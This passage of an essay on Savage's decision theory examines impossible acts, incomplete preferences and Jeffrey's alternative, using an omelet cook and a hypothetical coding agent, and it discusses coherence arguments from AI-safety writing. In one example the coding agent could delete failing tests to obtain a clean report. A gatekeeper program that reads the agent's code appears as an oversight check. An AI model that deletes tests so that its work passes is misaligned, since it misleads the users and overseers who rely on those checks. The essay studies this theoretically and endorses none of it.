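where *α*(*x*) is between 0 and 1 and measures how far the agent trusts its own description of the problem. If *x*₀ has value 0.5 and *α* is 0.9 throughout, an omelet worth 1 has a constant act worth 0.95, and no omelet, worth 0, has one worth 0.05. Savage's agent has an *α* of 1. So does a program that treats its list of states as complete, unless someone has told it to allow for omissions. Modica's agent still ranks every act, including the impossible ones, so this is a correction to Savage's account of the judgement and not a way to avoid making it.

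Gilboa and his co-authors distinguish raw preferences, such as choosing chocolate cake over broccoli without thinking, from reasoned choice. This distinction bears on how someone would judge an unfamiliar act. In their example, Bob has to choose between a sure outcome and a bet on whether a nuclear war will break out in Asia within five years. They think it would be irrational for him to have a ready-made preference, and that he should first consider how likely the war is.

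Reasoning can derive many preferences from a few. Someone who has a reason to prefer *f* to *g* and another to prefer *g* to *h* can combine them into a reason to prefer *f* to *h*. P2, P3 and P4 can also be used to derive new preferences from old ones. Gilboa and colleagues point out that completeness is different, because it requires an agent to rank any two acts but gives no help in ranking them. Under P3, anyone who prefers an omelet to no omelet must also prefer it given a rotten egg. This gives the cook little help with "reversed bowl", because Savage defines the first of these preferences by means of constant acts, which are also impossible.

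Truman Bewley's theory, which they mention as an alternative, drops completeness. The agent has a set of probabilities and prefers one act to another only if it has the higher expected utility under all of them. With the earlier utilities, a cook whose probabilities for a good egg run from 0.85 to 0.95 prefers both the saucer and the bowl to throwing the egg away. The saucer has the higher expected utility when the probability is 0.85 (0.92 against 0.85), but the bowl has the higher one when it is 0.95 (0.95 against 0.94), so the cook has no preference between them. The cook still has to do something with the egg, and may fall back on a habit.

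### Preferences that people construct when asked

In *Savage Revisited*, Shafer (1986) goes further and treats preference and probability in general as things people construct. He thinks people also construct small worlds, building a framework of states and consequences in order to make judgements. Experiments had shown by then that people often violate the postulates. Unlike many theorists at the time, Shafer considers this relevant to a theory of how people *should* choose, because he thinks the argument for the postulates itself relies on assumptions that experiments have refuted.

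Meacham and Weisberg give an everyday example that fits his view. Many people will drive across town to pay 40 dollars instead of 50 for groceries, but not to pay 2,285 instead of 2,295 for a computer, though they would save ten dollars either way. If people looked up how they rank ten dollars against a drive, it should not matter what they were buying. They probably work out an answer on the spot, and the price in front of them affects it. The example is not decisive, since someone might just enjoy a bargain.

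Shafer regards an expected-utility analysis as an argument by analogy. It compares a decision to a gambler's decision in a pure game of chance, and the comparison may or may not be convincing. A casino can attach any prize to any number on the wheel, so a gambler could face every function from numbers to prizes. In the omelet problem, the cook's uncertainty about the egg may be like the gambler's uncertainty about the wheel, but nobody can attach a six-egg omelet to a rotten egg. The analogy therefore supports assigning a probability to the egg being rotten better than it supports ranking all 36 acts.

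In his earlier work *Constructive Probability*, Shafer proposed building degrees of belief from evidence too confusing to judge as a whole by dividing it into independent parts, judging each separately and combining the results by formal rules. He later credited Savage with helping to free subjective judgement from an exaggerated frequency theory of probability. But in the 1988 reprint of *Savage Revisited* he complains that the idea that expected utility is the only rational standard now obstructs the development of other tools.

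Savage could accept much of this. When he reconsidered his choices in Allais's problem, he seems to have constructed a preference, using P2 as a guide. If people construct their preferences anyway, they may as well construct consistent ones. But constructing a preference takes effort, and a person needs a reason to make that effort. Savage had a reason, because someone could have offered him those lotteries. The cook has no comparable reason to construct a preference about "reversed bowl".

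### Natural and constructed states

The effort also depends on where the states come from. In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) find the axioms more persuasive when the problem supplies the states than when a theorist has to construct them. They compare two experiments that the economist Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, in which people who dislike unknown odds violate P2.

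In the first example, an urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the rest are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone who dislikes unknown odds prefers a bet on red to a bet on blue, but prefers a bet on "not red" to a bet on "not blue". These preferences violate P2. The bets on red and blue both lose if the ball is yellow, and the other two both win, so under P2 anyone who prefers red to blue must also prefer "not blue" to "not red". The states are the three colours, and the bettor can see which one is drawn.

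The second experiment uses two urns. One is known to hold 50 black and 50 red balls, and the other holds 100 balls in unknown proportions. The bettor chooses an urn and a colour, and someone draws one ball from that urn. Many people prefer the known urn, whichever colour they bet on. To show that they violate P2, one has to construct four states, each specifying what a draw from *each* urn would produce.

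| Bet | Known black, unknown black | Known black, unknown red | Known red, unknown black | Known red, unknown red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black from the known urn | Win | Win | Lose | Lose |
| Red from the unknown urn | Lose | Win | Lose | Win |
| Black from the unknown urn | Win | Lose | Win | Lose |
| Red from the known urn | Lose | Lose | Win | Win |

The first two bets have the same results in the two middle columns. Swapping "win" and "lose" there turns the first bet into the third and the second into the fourth. By P2, anyone who prefers black from the known urn to red from the unknown urn must therefore prefer black from the unknown urn to red from the known urn, but these bettors prefer red from the known urn.

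Gilboa and colleagues find this case against the bettors less convincing. The middle columns form the event that one urn would give a black ball and the other a red one, and the bettor never learns whether it happened. The first experiment has 2³ = 8 possible bets, all easy to imagine. The second has four states and therefore 2⁴ = 16 conceivable acts, but only four are available. The 16 acts form 120 pairs, only six of which consist of available bets. A third urn would raise the number of available bets to six and the number of conceivable acts to 2⁸ = 256. They describe the set of conceivable acts as larger by "two orders of magnitude", which here means exponentiating twice rather than multiplying by a hundred.

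The example of someone who must start a business in one of two industries is better than the two urns, because an experimenter could easily draw from both urns and offer the other twelve bets as well. A state has to specify how each business would turn out, but the founder starts only one and never learns how the other would have done. No experimenter can run both histories and offer a bet on how they compare.

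They conclude that a person may reasonably give up completeness, or even P2, rather than invent a probability without evidence. They accept "with a heavy sigh" that violating P2 has a real drawback. Their argument is stronger against completeness, because an agent can decline to rank bets on unobservable events and still follow P2 wherever it has preferences.

Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, reports that Savage called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply his theory outside a small world. Savage did use the idea of one grand decision about how to live, but in a passage that Modica quotes, he says he did so "tongue in cheek". He objected to the grand decision because nobody could carry out such a task, not because some of its acts were impossible. A small world reduces the work but may still contain impossible acts. The omelet problem has only two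 states, both as natural as the colours in Ellsberg's first urn, yet 27 of its 36 acts assign a consequence to a state in which it cannot occur. Bets on the urns avoid this because their consequences are sums of money, which can be paid whichever colour is drawn.

### A ranking computed from probabilities and utilities

According to *Rationality of Belief*, the only known way to be sure of ranking every act in line with Savage's axioms is to choose a probability and a utility function first and then maximize expected utility.

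A program can do this easily. Suppose it stores the confident cook's probabilities and utilities. Given any of the 36 functions, it looks up two utilities, multiplies each by its probability and adds the results. It gives the bowl 0.90 and "reversed bowl" 0.10, and the second calculation is no harder than the first. If we add coin tosses, the program can rank any act with finitely many consequences that someone describes to it, and so can a person with a pencil.

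So the ranking exists, and the program weighs the miracle on a par with real prospects in that it applies the same arithmetic to both. It can do so only because nothing in the calculation represents the fact that a rotten egg cannot complete the omelet. Whether this counts as judging "reversed bowl" depends on whether a judge must have some grasp of what the act would involve. If so, the program has produced a number without judging the act.

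Suppose a programmer adds a line of code that rejects any act in which a consequence occurs in the wrong state. The program then ranks nine acts and rejects the other 27. It still uses the saucer, and it makes the same choice as the original program in every situation that could arise in a kitchen. Savage's theorem applies to the original program, once we add the tosses, but not to the modified one. The modified program violates completeness only for acts that nobody can perform, so the theorem gives the programmer little reason to delete the line.

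Savage's theorem derives probabilities from preferences, but this program computes its preferences from probabilities it already has. Its preference for betting on the egg over betting on an 80 percent spinner therefore can't explain why it assigns a probability of 0.9 to the egg being good, because it has that preference only because of the 0.9. We also don't need the theorem to find the number, since we can read it in the program's memory.

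The theorem cannot justify the number for the same reason. Gaifman and Liu note that if the postulates for preference could be justified directly, they would justify using probability and utility. But that requires a reason to have such preferences that does not already assume expected utility. Even consistent numbers may be absurd. Gilboa and his co-authors imagine a graduate student who is certain that he is one of the best economists in the world. When he fails his exams, he concludes that his professors are not clever enough to appreciate him, yet he may satisfy all of Savage's axioms.

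People are harder to inspect than programs, and the theorem does not reveal their internal states. Meacham and Weisberg point out that a cash machine can be represented as a human bank teller with a tireless work ethic. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximizes expected utility and then acquires Moriarty's beliefs and desires while somehow keeping his original preferences. The probabilities and utilities derived from the theorem would stay the same, but they would no longer match Holmes's beliefs and desires.

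The explanation can also run from preferences to probabilities. Gaifman and Liu suggest that people can use preferences to clarify what they mean by "more probable". The cook, unsure how likely a good egg is, may settle on a probability by considering whether to stake a restaurant dinner on the egg or on a spinner. This works because the cook can have a feeling about the bet without calculating. If the feeling and the calculation disagree, the cook can revise either one. With "reversed bowl", the cook has only the calculation and no separate feeling to compare it with.

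### An extension of the preferences the agent has

Joyce requires only that an agent's actual preferences be *coherently extendible*, meaning that at least one complete ranking satisfies all the axioms and agrees with every preference and indifference the agent already has. The horse bettor's preferences fail this test. The cook who ranks only the three available acts passes it, and that ranking is compatible with many different probabilities for a good egg.

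Asking about more acts may not settle the probability, even if the cook ranks all nine acts that keep each consequence in its own column and every gamble among them that depends on coin tosses. The two cooks below agree on all of these rankings.

| Consequence | State in which it can occur | Confident cook (probability 0.9) | Even-odds cook (probability 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-egg omelet | Good | 1 | 1 |
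| Six-egg omelet, plus a saucer to wash | Good | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Five-egg omelet | Rotten | 0.80 | 0.267 |
| Five-egg omelet, plus a saucer to wash | Rotten | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Five-egg omelet, but a good egg destroyed | Good | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| No omelet, with all five good eggs destroyed | Rotten | 0 | 0 |

For each of the nine acts, subtracting 0.6 from the confident cook's expected utility and dividing the result by 0.6 gives the even-odds cook's. The saucer, for example, is worth 0.93 to the confident cook and 0.55 to the even-odds cook, and the bowl 0.90 and 0.50. This changes only the scale and the zero point, so the two cooks agree about how to rank the nine acts and about every coin-toss gamble. They also rank the six consequences in the same order. They disagree about "reversed bowl", which is much worse than the bowl for the confident cook and exactly as good for the even-odds cook.

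The same method works for every probability between 0 and 45/46 (about 0.978), and for higher probabilities if the order of the six consequences may change. As before, a change in probability is offset by a change in utility, but here every utility is state-independent. No consequence occurs in both columns, so we can rescale a whole column without giving any consequence two utilities. Savage's postulates therefore exclude none of these extensions.

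Any cook who ranks the nine acts by expected utility can extend that ranking to all 36, whatever probability the cook assigns to the egg being good. Requiring the extension therefore doesn't constrain the cook's ranking any further or help us infer that probability. Bets on prizes that can occur in both states, such as the restaurant dinner, are more informative because they fix the probability in every extension.

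Extendibility also needs a justification, since it is not obvious why a rational agent should care about a ranking it does not have. When the extension only adds coin tosses, there is a good reason to care, because a bookmaker could offer the new bets. That reason does not apply to "reversed bowl", which nobody could offer.

Meacham and Weisberg describe a related view, which they call the modal representation view. On this view, if a person's preferences *were* to satisfy the axioms, the resulting probability and utility functions would describe that person's beliefs and desires. Whether the functions would describe the cook's beliefs depends on how the cook came to have the missing preferences. A cook who had come to believe that rotten eggs could make omelets might well have changed other opinions about the egg, including how likely it was to be rotten.

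If a program stores a probability of 0.9 in a table, we have a reason to extend its ranking with 0.9, but only because we can look at the table. When a program chooses among the nine acts without storing any probability, its choices fit 0.5 as well as 0.9, so a theorist can extend its ranking with either.

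## AI agents' decision problems

An agent that runs on a language model usually stores no table of probabilities and utilities. For example, suppose a coding agent, a program that writes and changes software for a user, has finished a patch that the user wants released tonight. It can release the patch now, run the full set of tests first, or ask the user, who knows the code and would notice a fault. The two states are that the patch would pass the tests and that it would fail them. We assume for now that the tests never err. The numbers in brackets are invented utilities.

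| Act | Patch would pass the tests | Patch would fail the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | Sound patch out early (1) | Faulty patch out (0) |
| Run tests first | Tests passed and release on time (0.9) | Tests failed and release late (0.6) |
| Ask the user | User approved and release on time (0.8) | User found the fault and release late (0.7) |

If *p* is the probability that the patch would pass, releasing it has an expected utility of *p*, testing has 0.6 + 0.3*p*, and asking has 0.7 + 0.1*p*. The agent should ask when *p* is below 1/2, test when *p* is between 1/2 and 6/7, and release when *p* is above 6/7.

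As in the omelet problem, Savage's theorem would have the agent rank 33 acts that it cannot perform, including these (the names are invented).

| Act | Patch would pass the tests | Patch would fail the tests | What it would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed pass | Tests passed and release on time | Tests passed and release on time | A patch that fails the tests also passes them |
| Reversed tests | Tests failed and release late | Tests passed and release on time | The tests give the opposite of the result they would give |
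| Insight | Sound patch out early | User found the fault and release late | The agent knows whether the patch is sound before testing it |

"Insight" is merely unavailable. The other two acts contradict the description of the states, and "guaranteed pass" is also a constant act.

The coding agent has an option the cook lacked, because it can delete the tests that fail. If the consequence is only "a clean test report and a release on time", the agent can bring it about in both states. This description is too coarse for an agent that cares about the software, because a clean report is worth much less when the patch is faulty. But if we add to the description that the tests were intact, nobody can produce the consequence in that state. An agent that cared only about the report would not have this problem, so it would fit Savage's theory better than the agent the user wanted.

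### An agent inside the world it models

Savage's states describe only what the agent does not control, so the agent has no probability for its own acts, such as running the tests. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call such agents dualistic. Their example is Alexei, who plays a video game from the outside, pressing buttons and watching the screen. He can hold the whole game in his head and never has to think about himself. Their other agent, Emmy, is part of the world she is trying to improve. Which action she will choose is a fact about that world, and her head is too small to hold a full description of the world.

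The coding agent is in Emmy's position. It runs on machines that it may have to repair, and it reads some code that it wrote earlier. To decide whether to reserve a test server for tonight, it needs an opinion about whether it will run the tests.

A theory that treats the agent as one more physical system has two requirements to meet, richness and austerity. Richness means that the model includes every proposition the agent can consider, including propositions about itself. Austerity means that the model leaves out whatever the agent is certain cannot happen. Savage's framework violates richness by keeping acts out of the states, and it violates austerity by including "guaranteed pass". Repairing one does not repair the other. Gaifman and Liu's smaller domain removes many impossible acts, but their agent still has no probability for what it will do. (An agent in Jeffrey's theory can have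 one.)

Richness creates a problem that Savage avoids. His idealized agent has unlimited powers of deduction, so if it knew its own code, it could deduce what it was going to do. Suppose it deduces that it will run the tests. "I release the patch now" then has probability zero, so the agent would have to divide by zero to calculate its expected utility given that it releases. Under austerity, the agent would even have to drop that option from its model.

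Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that can fail badly at choosing between five dollars and ten. It searches for proofs about the results of its actions, and it will take the five dollars if it can prove the sentence "If I take five, I get five, and if I take ten, I get nothing."

1. Suppose a proof of the sentence exists. The program finds it and takes the five dollars.
2. The first half of the sentence is then true. So is the second half, because in logic a conditional with a false antecedent is true.
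3. So if the sentence is provable, it is true, and the program can prove this much about itself.
4. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a system that can prove "if this sentence is provable, it is true" can also prove the sentence.
5. Given enough time, the program therefore finds the proof and takes the five dollars.

A little uncertainty about its own behaviour may not help the agent. In another of their examples, an agent is confident that it will take the left path and thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects going right to end badly because it would then be insane. Similarly, a coding agent that thinks it would skip the tests only if something had corrupted it will expect skipping them to end in disaster, even if the release only corrects a spelling mistake.

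Demski and Garrabrant take the example to show that nobody can yet say formally what it means for an agent to consider an act it won't perform. They do not predict that intelligent machines will get stuck like this. Savage's agent cannot make the mistake, because its table specifies the consequence of every act in every state, whichever act the agent performs. But someone who writes down that table from the outside has already separated the agent from the rest of the world, which Demski and Garrabrant call "most of the work".

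Separating them is especially hard when others predict the agent. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. Suppose the coding agent faces a similar gatekeeper program, which reads the agent's code in the afternoon and suspends its release rights for the following week if it predicts an untested release tonight. A suspension lowers utility by 0.3. Suppose also that *p* is 0.9, so that releasing now is worth 0.90 and testing is worth 0.87 before we account for a possible suspension.

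| How we choose the states | Release now | Run tests first |
|---|---|---|
| The gatekeeper has suspended the rights (probability *q*), or has not | 0.90 − 0.3*q* | 0.87 − 0.3*q* |
| The gatekeeper has predicted the agent correctly (probability 0.9), or has not | 0.90 − 0.27 = 0.63 | 0.87 − 0.03 = 0.84 |

The agent should release the patch under the first choice of states and test under the second. It can satisfy Savage's postulates either way. The argument for the first choice is that the gatekeeper has already acted by tonight, so whether its prediction was *correct* still depends partly on what the agent does and cannot be a state. The argument for the second is that agents that reason in the first way are the ones that lose their release rights. Philosophers have argued about such cases since Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. Savage's theorem cannot settle the argument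 because it applies only once we have chosen the states.

### Acts that change the odds

In Savage's framework, the agent's acts must not influence which state obtains. Suppose the tests can miss faults, and the coding agent aims to avoid a fault report from a customer tomorrow. It assigns a report a probability of 0.3 if it releases now and 0.1 if it tests first. "A customer reports a fault" cannot be an event in Savage's sense, because it has no single probability that holds whichever act the agent chooses.

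One can avoid this with the construction that Fishburn describes, in which each state specifies what would happen under each act.

| State | If the agent releases now | If the agent tests first | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault shows either way | Report | Report | *x* |
| Testing helps | Report | No report | 0.3 − *x* |
| Testing hurts | No report | Report | 0.1 − *x* |
| No fault shows | No report | No report | 0.6 + *x* |

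The acts no longer influence the states, and the agent needs only the probabilities 0.3 and 0.1 to decide. These do not determine *x*, which can be anything from 0 to 0.1. Evidence about tonight's release will not determine *x* either, because the agent, like the founder in Gilboa and his co-authors' example, never learns what the other choice would have led to. Savage's agent must still have an exact value for *x*, because it ranks bets on the first row against bets on coin tosses.

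Researchers who build AI agents usually don't put decision problems in Savage's form. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard description in which the probability of an outcome depends on the action: *P*ₛₛ′(*a*) is the probability that action *a* in situation *s* leads to situation *s*′. One of the paper's test environments has 20 situations and 5 actions. Putting a single step of it into Savage's form would take 20⁵ = 3,200,000 states, each specifying where all five actions would lead. The number of functions from those states to the 20 situations has more than four million digits, and the agent can perform only five of these functions.

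### Outcomes the agent had no concept of

An agent smaller than its world cannot list every possibility in advance. *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness* (Dietrich, 2018) gives the example of a planner who must decide where on an island to build a nuclear power plant. The planner may never have thought of a tsunami, or may have thought of one without distinguishing whether it comes from the east or the west. An agent's list of outcomes can likewise be incomplete or coarse.

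Savage's agent has one fixed list of states and one fixed list of consequences. Dietrich's agent moves between contexts, each with its own lists and its own ranking of all functions from the listed states to the listed consequences. Dietrich's six axioms are versions of Savage's P1 to P6, and some of them connect the contexts. For example, if two acts have the same consequence in certain states, describing those states in more detail does not change the agent's preference between the acts.

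Dietrich proves that an agent satisfies the axioms exactly when it maximizes expected utility in every context and revises its numbers by three rules:

1. The utilities of outcomes that are on both the old and the new list change only in scale and zero point.
2. The probabilities of events composed of states on both lists keep their ratios.
3. There are enough events, such as results of coin tosses, whose probabilities stay the same however the agent describes the states.

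With a single context, this is Savage's theorem for finitely many outcomes.

Suppose the coding agent gives "would pass" a probability of 0.8 and "would fail" 0.2. It then discovers that the test server may be down, which it had never considered, and gives this a probability of 0.1. The second rule keeps the old probabilities at four to one, so they become 0.72 and 0.18. The agent also discovers that a release can destroy customers' data. If it gives that outcome a utility of 0, the three outcomes that had utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0 might move to 1, 0.99 and 0.9. The first rule allows this because the gap between the first two utilities is still a ninth of the gap between the second and third.

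The rules don't say how probable the newly discovered state should be, and they allow large changes when the agent splits an old state. Suppose the agent realizes that a patch can pass every test and still break another team's program, so that "would pass" becomes two states. "Would fail" is then the only state on both lists, and its probability may go from 0.2 to 0.15 or to 0.4 without violating the second rule. An agent can therefore satisfy all six axioms and still choose differently when someone describes the same decision in different words. This matters for a coding agent whose instructions may mention some risks and not others.

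Dietrich's theorem makes Savage's infinite state space more realistic. It allows the agent to have finitely many states in every context, as long as the agent could refine them when necessary, for instance by adding three throws of a die, without changing its other preferences. A program with limited memory could do this for a while, but the theorem sets no limit on how fine the states may have to become.

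However, the full act domain remains. In each context the agent must rank every function from the states it knows to the outcomes it knows, so it must still rank "guaranteed pass". Dietrich also assumes that any list of outcomes the agent ever has can occur together with any list of states it ever has. Suppose the coding agent learns about a new security scan and acquires the state "the patch would fail the scan" and the outcome "the patch failed the scan" at the same moment. The assumption requires another context in which the agent has one of these concepts but not the other, and a program may have no such context.

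### The coherence argument

Savage's theorem describes agents whose preferences satisfy his postulates. Some writers on AI safety argue that advanced AI agents will have such preferences, because agents without them would do badly by their own standards. Their argument uses the notion of a dominated option, which is worse than another available option in some respect the agent cares about and better in none.

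1. An agent that violates an axiom of expected utility theory will choose a dominated option in some situation.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI agents will not choose dominated options.
3. So they will satisfy the axioms.
4. An agent that satisfies the axioms acts as if it maximized expected utility.
5. So sufficiently advanced AI agents will act as if they maximized expected utility.

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, traces the first hints of this argument to Stephen Omohundro and a fuller version to Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still uses it, giving coherence theorems as one reason to expect agents to maximize utility, alongside competition, which may favour such agents. Other work, such as *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), starts by assuming an agent that maximizes expected utility, whatever its final goals.

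In step 4, Bales uses a theorem like von Neumann and Morgenstern's and assumes that the agent has probabilities. Using Savage's theorem instead would let us drop that assumption, but the axioms in steps 1 and 3 would then have to include P6 and a ranking of the full act domain.

#### Does breaking an axiom cost anything?

In 2023, Elliott Thornley, whom Bales cites, objected to step 1. Savage's theorem and others like it are often presented as proof that an agent must maximize expected utility or choose dominated options, but they imply only that an agent that does not maximize expected utility violates one of their conditions. They do not imply that the violation will ever make the agent worse off. Satisfying Savage's postulates does not guarantee that an agent avoids dominated options either, since with the full domain it can be indifferent between an act and one that dominates it. The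 complete class theorem is about dominated policies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

Step 1 therefore needs a separate argument for each axiom. The usual argument is a money pump, a series of trades that an agent will accept although it ends up with less than it had. A money pump for the completeness axiom might work as follows. The coding agent has no preference between releasing the patch tonight with a known limitation (*A*) and releasing a cleaner version tomorrow (*B*). It is not indifferent between them, because it still would not prefer *A* if *A* were a dollar cheaper. Let *A*⁻ be the same as *A* but with a dollar wasted on server time. The agent prefers *A* to *A*⁻ but has no preference between *B* and either of them. It might therefore trade *A* for *B* and then *B* for *A*⁻, which would leave it a dollar worse off.

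Thornley replies that the agent doesn't have to make both trades. It can follow the rule of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up *A*, it refuses *A*⁻ and keeps *B*. This doesn't go against its preferences, since it never preferred *A*⁻ to *B*. The rule protects the agent from every money pump for completeness, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can predict how it would respond to them.

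Defenders of the argument have replied that one can prove theorems about money pumps. Suppose an agent can name the price it would pay for any swap, and no trader can profit from a series of swaps that ends where it began. Then if the agent would pay to go from *A* to *B* and from *B* to *C*, it would not go from *C* back to *A* unless someone paid it. This is correct, but the theorem supports only transitivity, not completeness, because an agent that can price every swap already has complete preferences.

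A better reply is that Thornley's agent will come to resemble one with complete preferences. Once it has given up *A* for *B*, it treats *A*⁻ as worse than *B*. As it makes more choices, its history fills more of the gaps in its preferences, and someone who starts watching late may be unable to tell it from an agent that had complete preferences all along. But that history covers only options the agent has faced, and these will never include "guaranteed pass".

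#### Whether advanced agents would avoid exploitation

Bales also rejects the argument but disagrees with Thornley about where it fails. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness works if we only want to model how an AI agent behaves. According to Bales, the gap in step 1 is continuity, von Neumann and Morgenstern's counterpart to P6. An agent that violates continuity may pay a penny to avoid a ten percent risk of some terrible outcome, and the same penny to avoid any smaller risk of it, however tiny. This looks foolish, but each penny reduces the agent's risk, so the agent isn't certain to lose.

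Some people may want to build an agent that violates continuity. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes a lexicographic utility for an agent that should be useful and still let people switch it off. Such a utility is a list of numbers in which the second matters only when options tie on the first. For the coding agent, the first number might measure whether it obeys an order to stop, and the second how good the release is. If the agent applies this rule to risks, it violates continuity, because it will delay any release to avoid even the slightest chance of ignoring the order.

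Step 2 is also open to doubt. Its defenders argue that developers will put enormous effort into making AI agents competent, and that exploitable agents are less competent. Bales points out that company boards face fierce competition and still decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. For example, a board of three has cyclic preferences if Alice and Bob prefer *X* to *Y*, Bob and Carol prefer *Y* to *Z*, and Carol and Alice prefer *Z* to *X*. Few companies seem to suffer from this.

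Avoiding money pumps has little benefit, because nobody will offer the agent the trades involved. A swindler can also lie to the agent, and even perfectly consistent preferences don't protect against lies. Making preferences consistent takes effort that developers could spend on making the agent better informed, and calculating expected utility exactly is intractable when the states are detailed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) adds that for many utility functions, an agent with limited computing power may have to choose between satisfying the axioms and coming close to maximizing the function it started with.

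Even a successful argument might tell us little, because any behaviour fits some utility function if we can describe the outcomes as we like. In Bales's example, an agent pays a penny to trade an apple for a banana, another to trade the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. The agent seems to have been exploited, but we can also describe it as valuing "a banana at time 1", "a carrot at time 2" and "an apple at time 3", and so as maximizing its utility throughout. The argument's conclusion therefore rules out no behaviour unless we know something about the agent's goals.

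Bales thinks a weaker version of the argument may survive, in which the risk of exploitation pushes AI agents *towards* maximizing expected utility, mostly in situations they are likely to meet. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, likewise argues for such a force rather than claiming a proof. This is the most plausible form of the argument, but the force acts only where the agent could face a choice that would leave it worse off. The coding agent may learn to avoid paying for the same server twice, but the force gives it no reason to rank "reversed tests".

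### Consistent choices that fit many probabilities

Anyone who uses Savage's theorem in step 4 therefore has to decide which preferences the argument is about. If it is about preferences over the full act domain, the theorem gives a unique probability, but step 1 fails because no one can exploit a missing preference between acts that no one can offer. If it is about preferences over the acts the agent can perform, step 1 is more plausible, but the agent can have consistent preferences among all of those acts without having any particular probability.

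The coding agent's three acts show this. With a probability of 0.8 that the patch would pass, releasing, testing and asking are worth 0.80, 0.84 and 0.78. As with the cook, a probability of 0.5 and suitably rescaled utilities give the same three values. An overseer who sees the agent run the tests cannot tell whether it considers a faulty patch fairly unlikely or as likely as a sound one. Nor can any trader make money from the difference. (*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) sets out conditions for testing whether an agent's reported beliefs match its actions, without requiring it to maximize expected utility strictly.)

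More varied tasks reveal more, and they need not include impossible acts. Richens and colleagues consider an agent that can pursue many different goals, each a sequence of up to *n* steps or a choice between such sequences. The agent's failure rate is δ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They prove that the agent's choices then determine an estimate of every transition probability *P*, with an error of at most

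√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

If *P* is 0.3 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 when *n* is 101 and at most about 0.02 when *n* is 1,001.

The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals. In a hypothetical example, someone could tell the coding agent to make 100 untested releases, but first to commit itself either to at most 30 fault reports or to more than 30. If the agent is competent, its choice shows which result is more likely, and changing the number 30 narrows down the probability that a release leads to a fault report. The method fails for goals that the agent must achieve in its next step. The paper proves that an agent with such goals can choose perfectly whatever the transition probabilities are, so its choices reveal nothing about them.

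Richens and colleagues point out that they need only the agent's chosen action for each goal, whereas Savage needs a ranking of all acts. Their requirement is much weaker, but they also give the agent its goals, so only the probabilities are left to find. De Finetti did much the same when he took money as the measure of value. The main theorem of Richens and colleagues also recovers the environment's true probabilities, not the agent's opinion of them. To recover that opinion, they have to assume that the agent has a model of the world and acts almost optimally according to it.

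Even a perfect version of this method could not determine *x*, the probability that a customer would report a fault whether or not the agent tested the patch first. The method finds the probability of a report after each act, but those two probabilities are consistent with any value of *x* from 0 to 0.1. The agent can achieve any goal that people set for it without estimating *x*.

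## Preferences over propositions instead of acts

The coding agent needs a value for *x* only because Savage's theory requires states that the agent's acts cannot influence. Richard Jeffrey's theory in *The Logic of Decision* (1965) drops that requirement, along with constant acts and arbitrary pairings of states with consequences. Bolker gave axioms for it in 1967.

Jeffrey's agent ranks propositions. A proposition is the set of possible worlds in which it is true. "The test server is down tonight" is a proposition, and so is "I run the tests first". An act is a proposition that the agent can make true. *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision* (Joyce 2000) describes preferring one proposition to another as preferring to learn that the first is true rather than that the second is.

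### Desirability

Suppose that *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ are all the ways in which a proposition *p* could be true, and that no two of them can be true together. The desirability of *p* is then

des(*p*) = *P*(*p*₁ | *p*) des(*p*₁) + … + *P*(*p*ₙ | *p*) des(*p*ₙ),

where *P*(*p*ᵢ | *p*) is the probability of *p*ᵢ given *p*. Suppose that for the coding agent a release without a fault report has desirability 1, a release with one has 0, and testing first subtracts 0.1. Releasing now has a desirability of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, and testing first has 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × (−0.1) = 0.8. The calculation uses the probability of a report given each act and never mentions *x*.

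The cook can also evaluate propositions that are not acts. Suppose the confident cook thinks the egg will go into the bowl with probability 0.2, into the saucer with probability 0.7 and into the bin with probability 0.1, whether or not it is good. With the earlier utilities as desirabilities, "the egg is good" has a desirability of 0.2 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.935, and "the egg is rotten" has 0.605.

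The theory has no counterpart to Savage's consequences. Savage treats a refreshing swim with friends as a consequence, but Broome points out that the swimmer might get cramp and might then drown, so the desirability of the swim depends on how likely these things are. One can always divide a proposition further, and the theory's formula gives the same answer whichever division one uses. Joyce calls this property partition invariance, and thinks every reasonable theory of choice needs it. Savage's formula is sure to be correct only when the consequences settle everything the agent cares about. Because the propositional theory doesn't require this, Jones can evaluate "I own a convertible" as it stands, without pretending that its value is the same on a long holiday as on a short one.

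Jeffrey's theory also removes the impossible acts. "The egg is rotten and completes a six-egg omelet" is false in every world the cook considers possible, so it is not ranked. The proposition closest to "foresight" is that the egg is good and goes into the bowl, or is rotten and goes into the bin. These two cases have probabilities of 0.18 and 0.01, so its desirability is (0.18 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.8)/0.19, or about 0.989. Savage's "foresight" is worth 0.98, because it keeps the probability of a good egg at 0.9. Jeffrey's agent never has to imagine a device that links the cook's conduct to the state of the egg.

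### Averaging and impartiality

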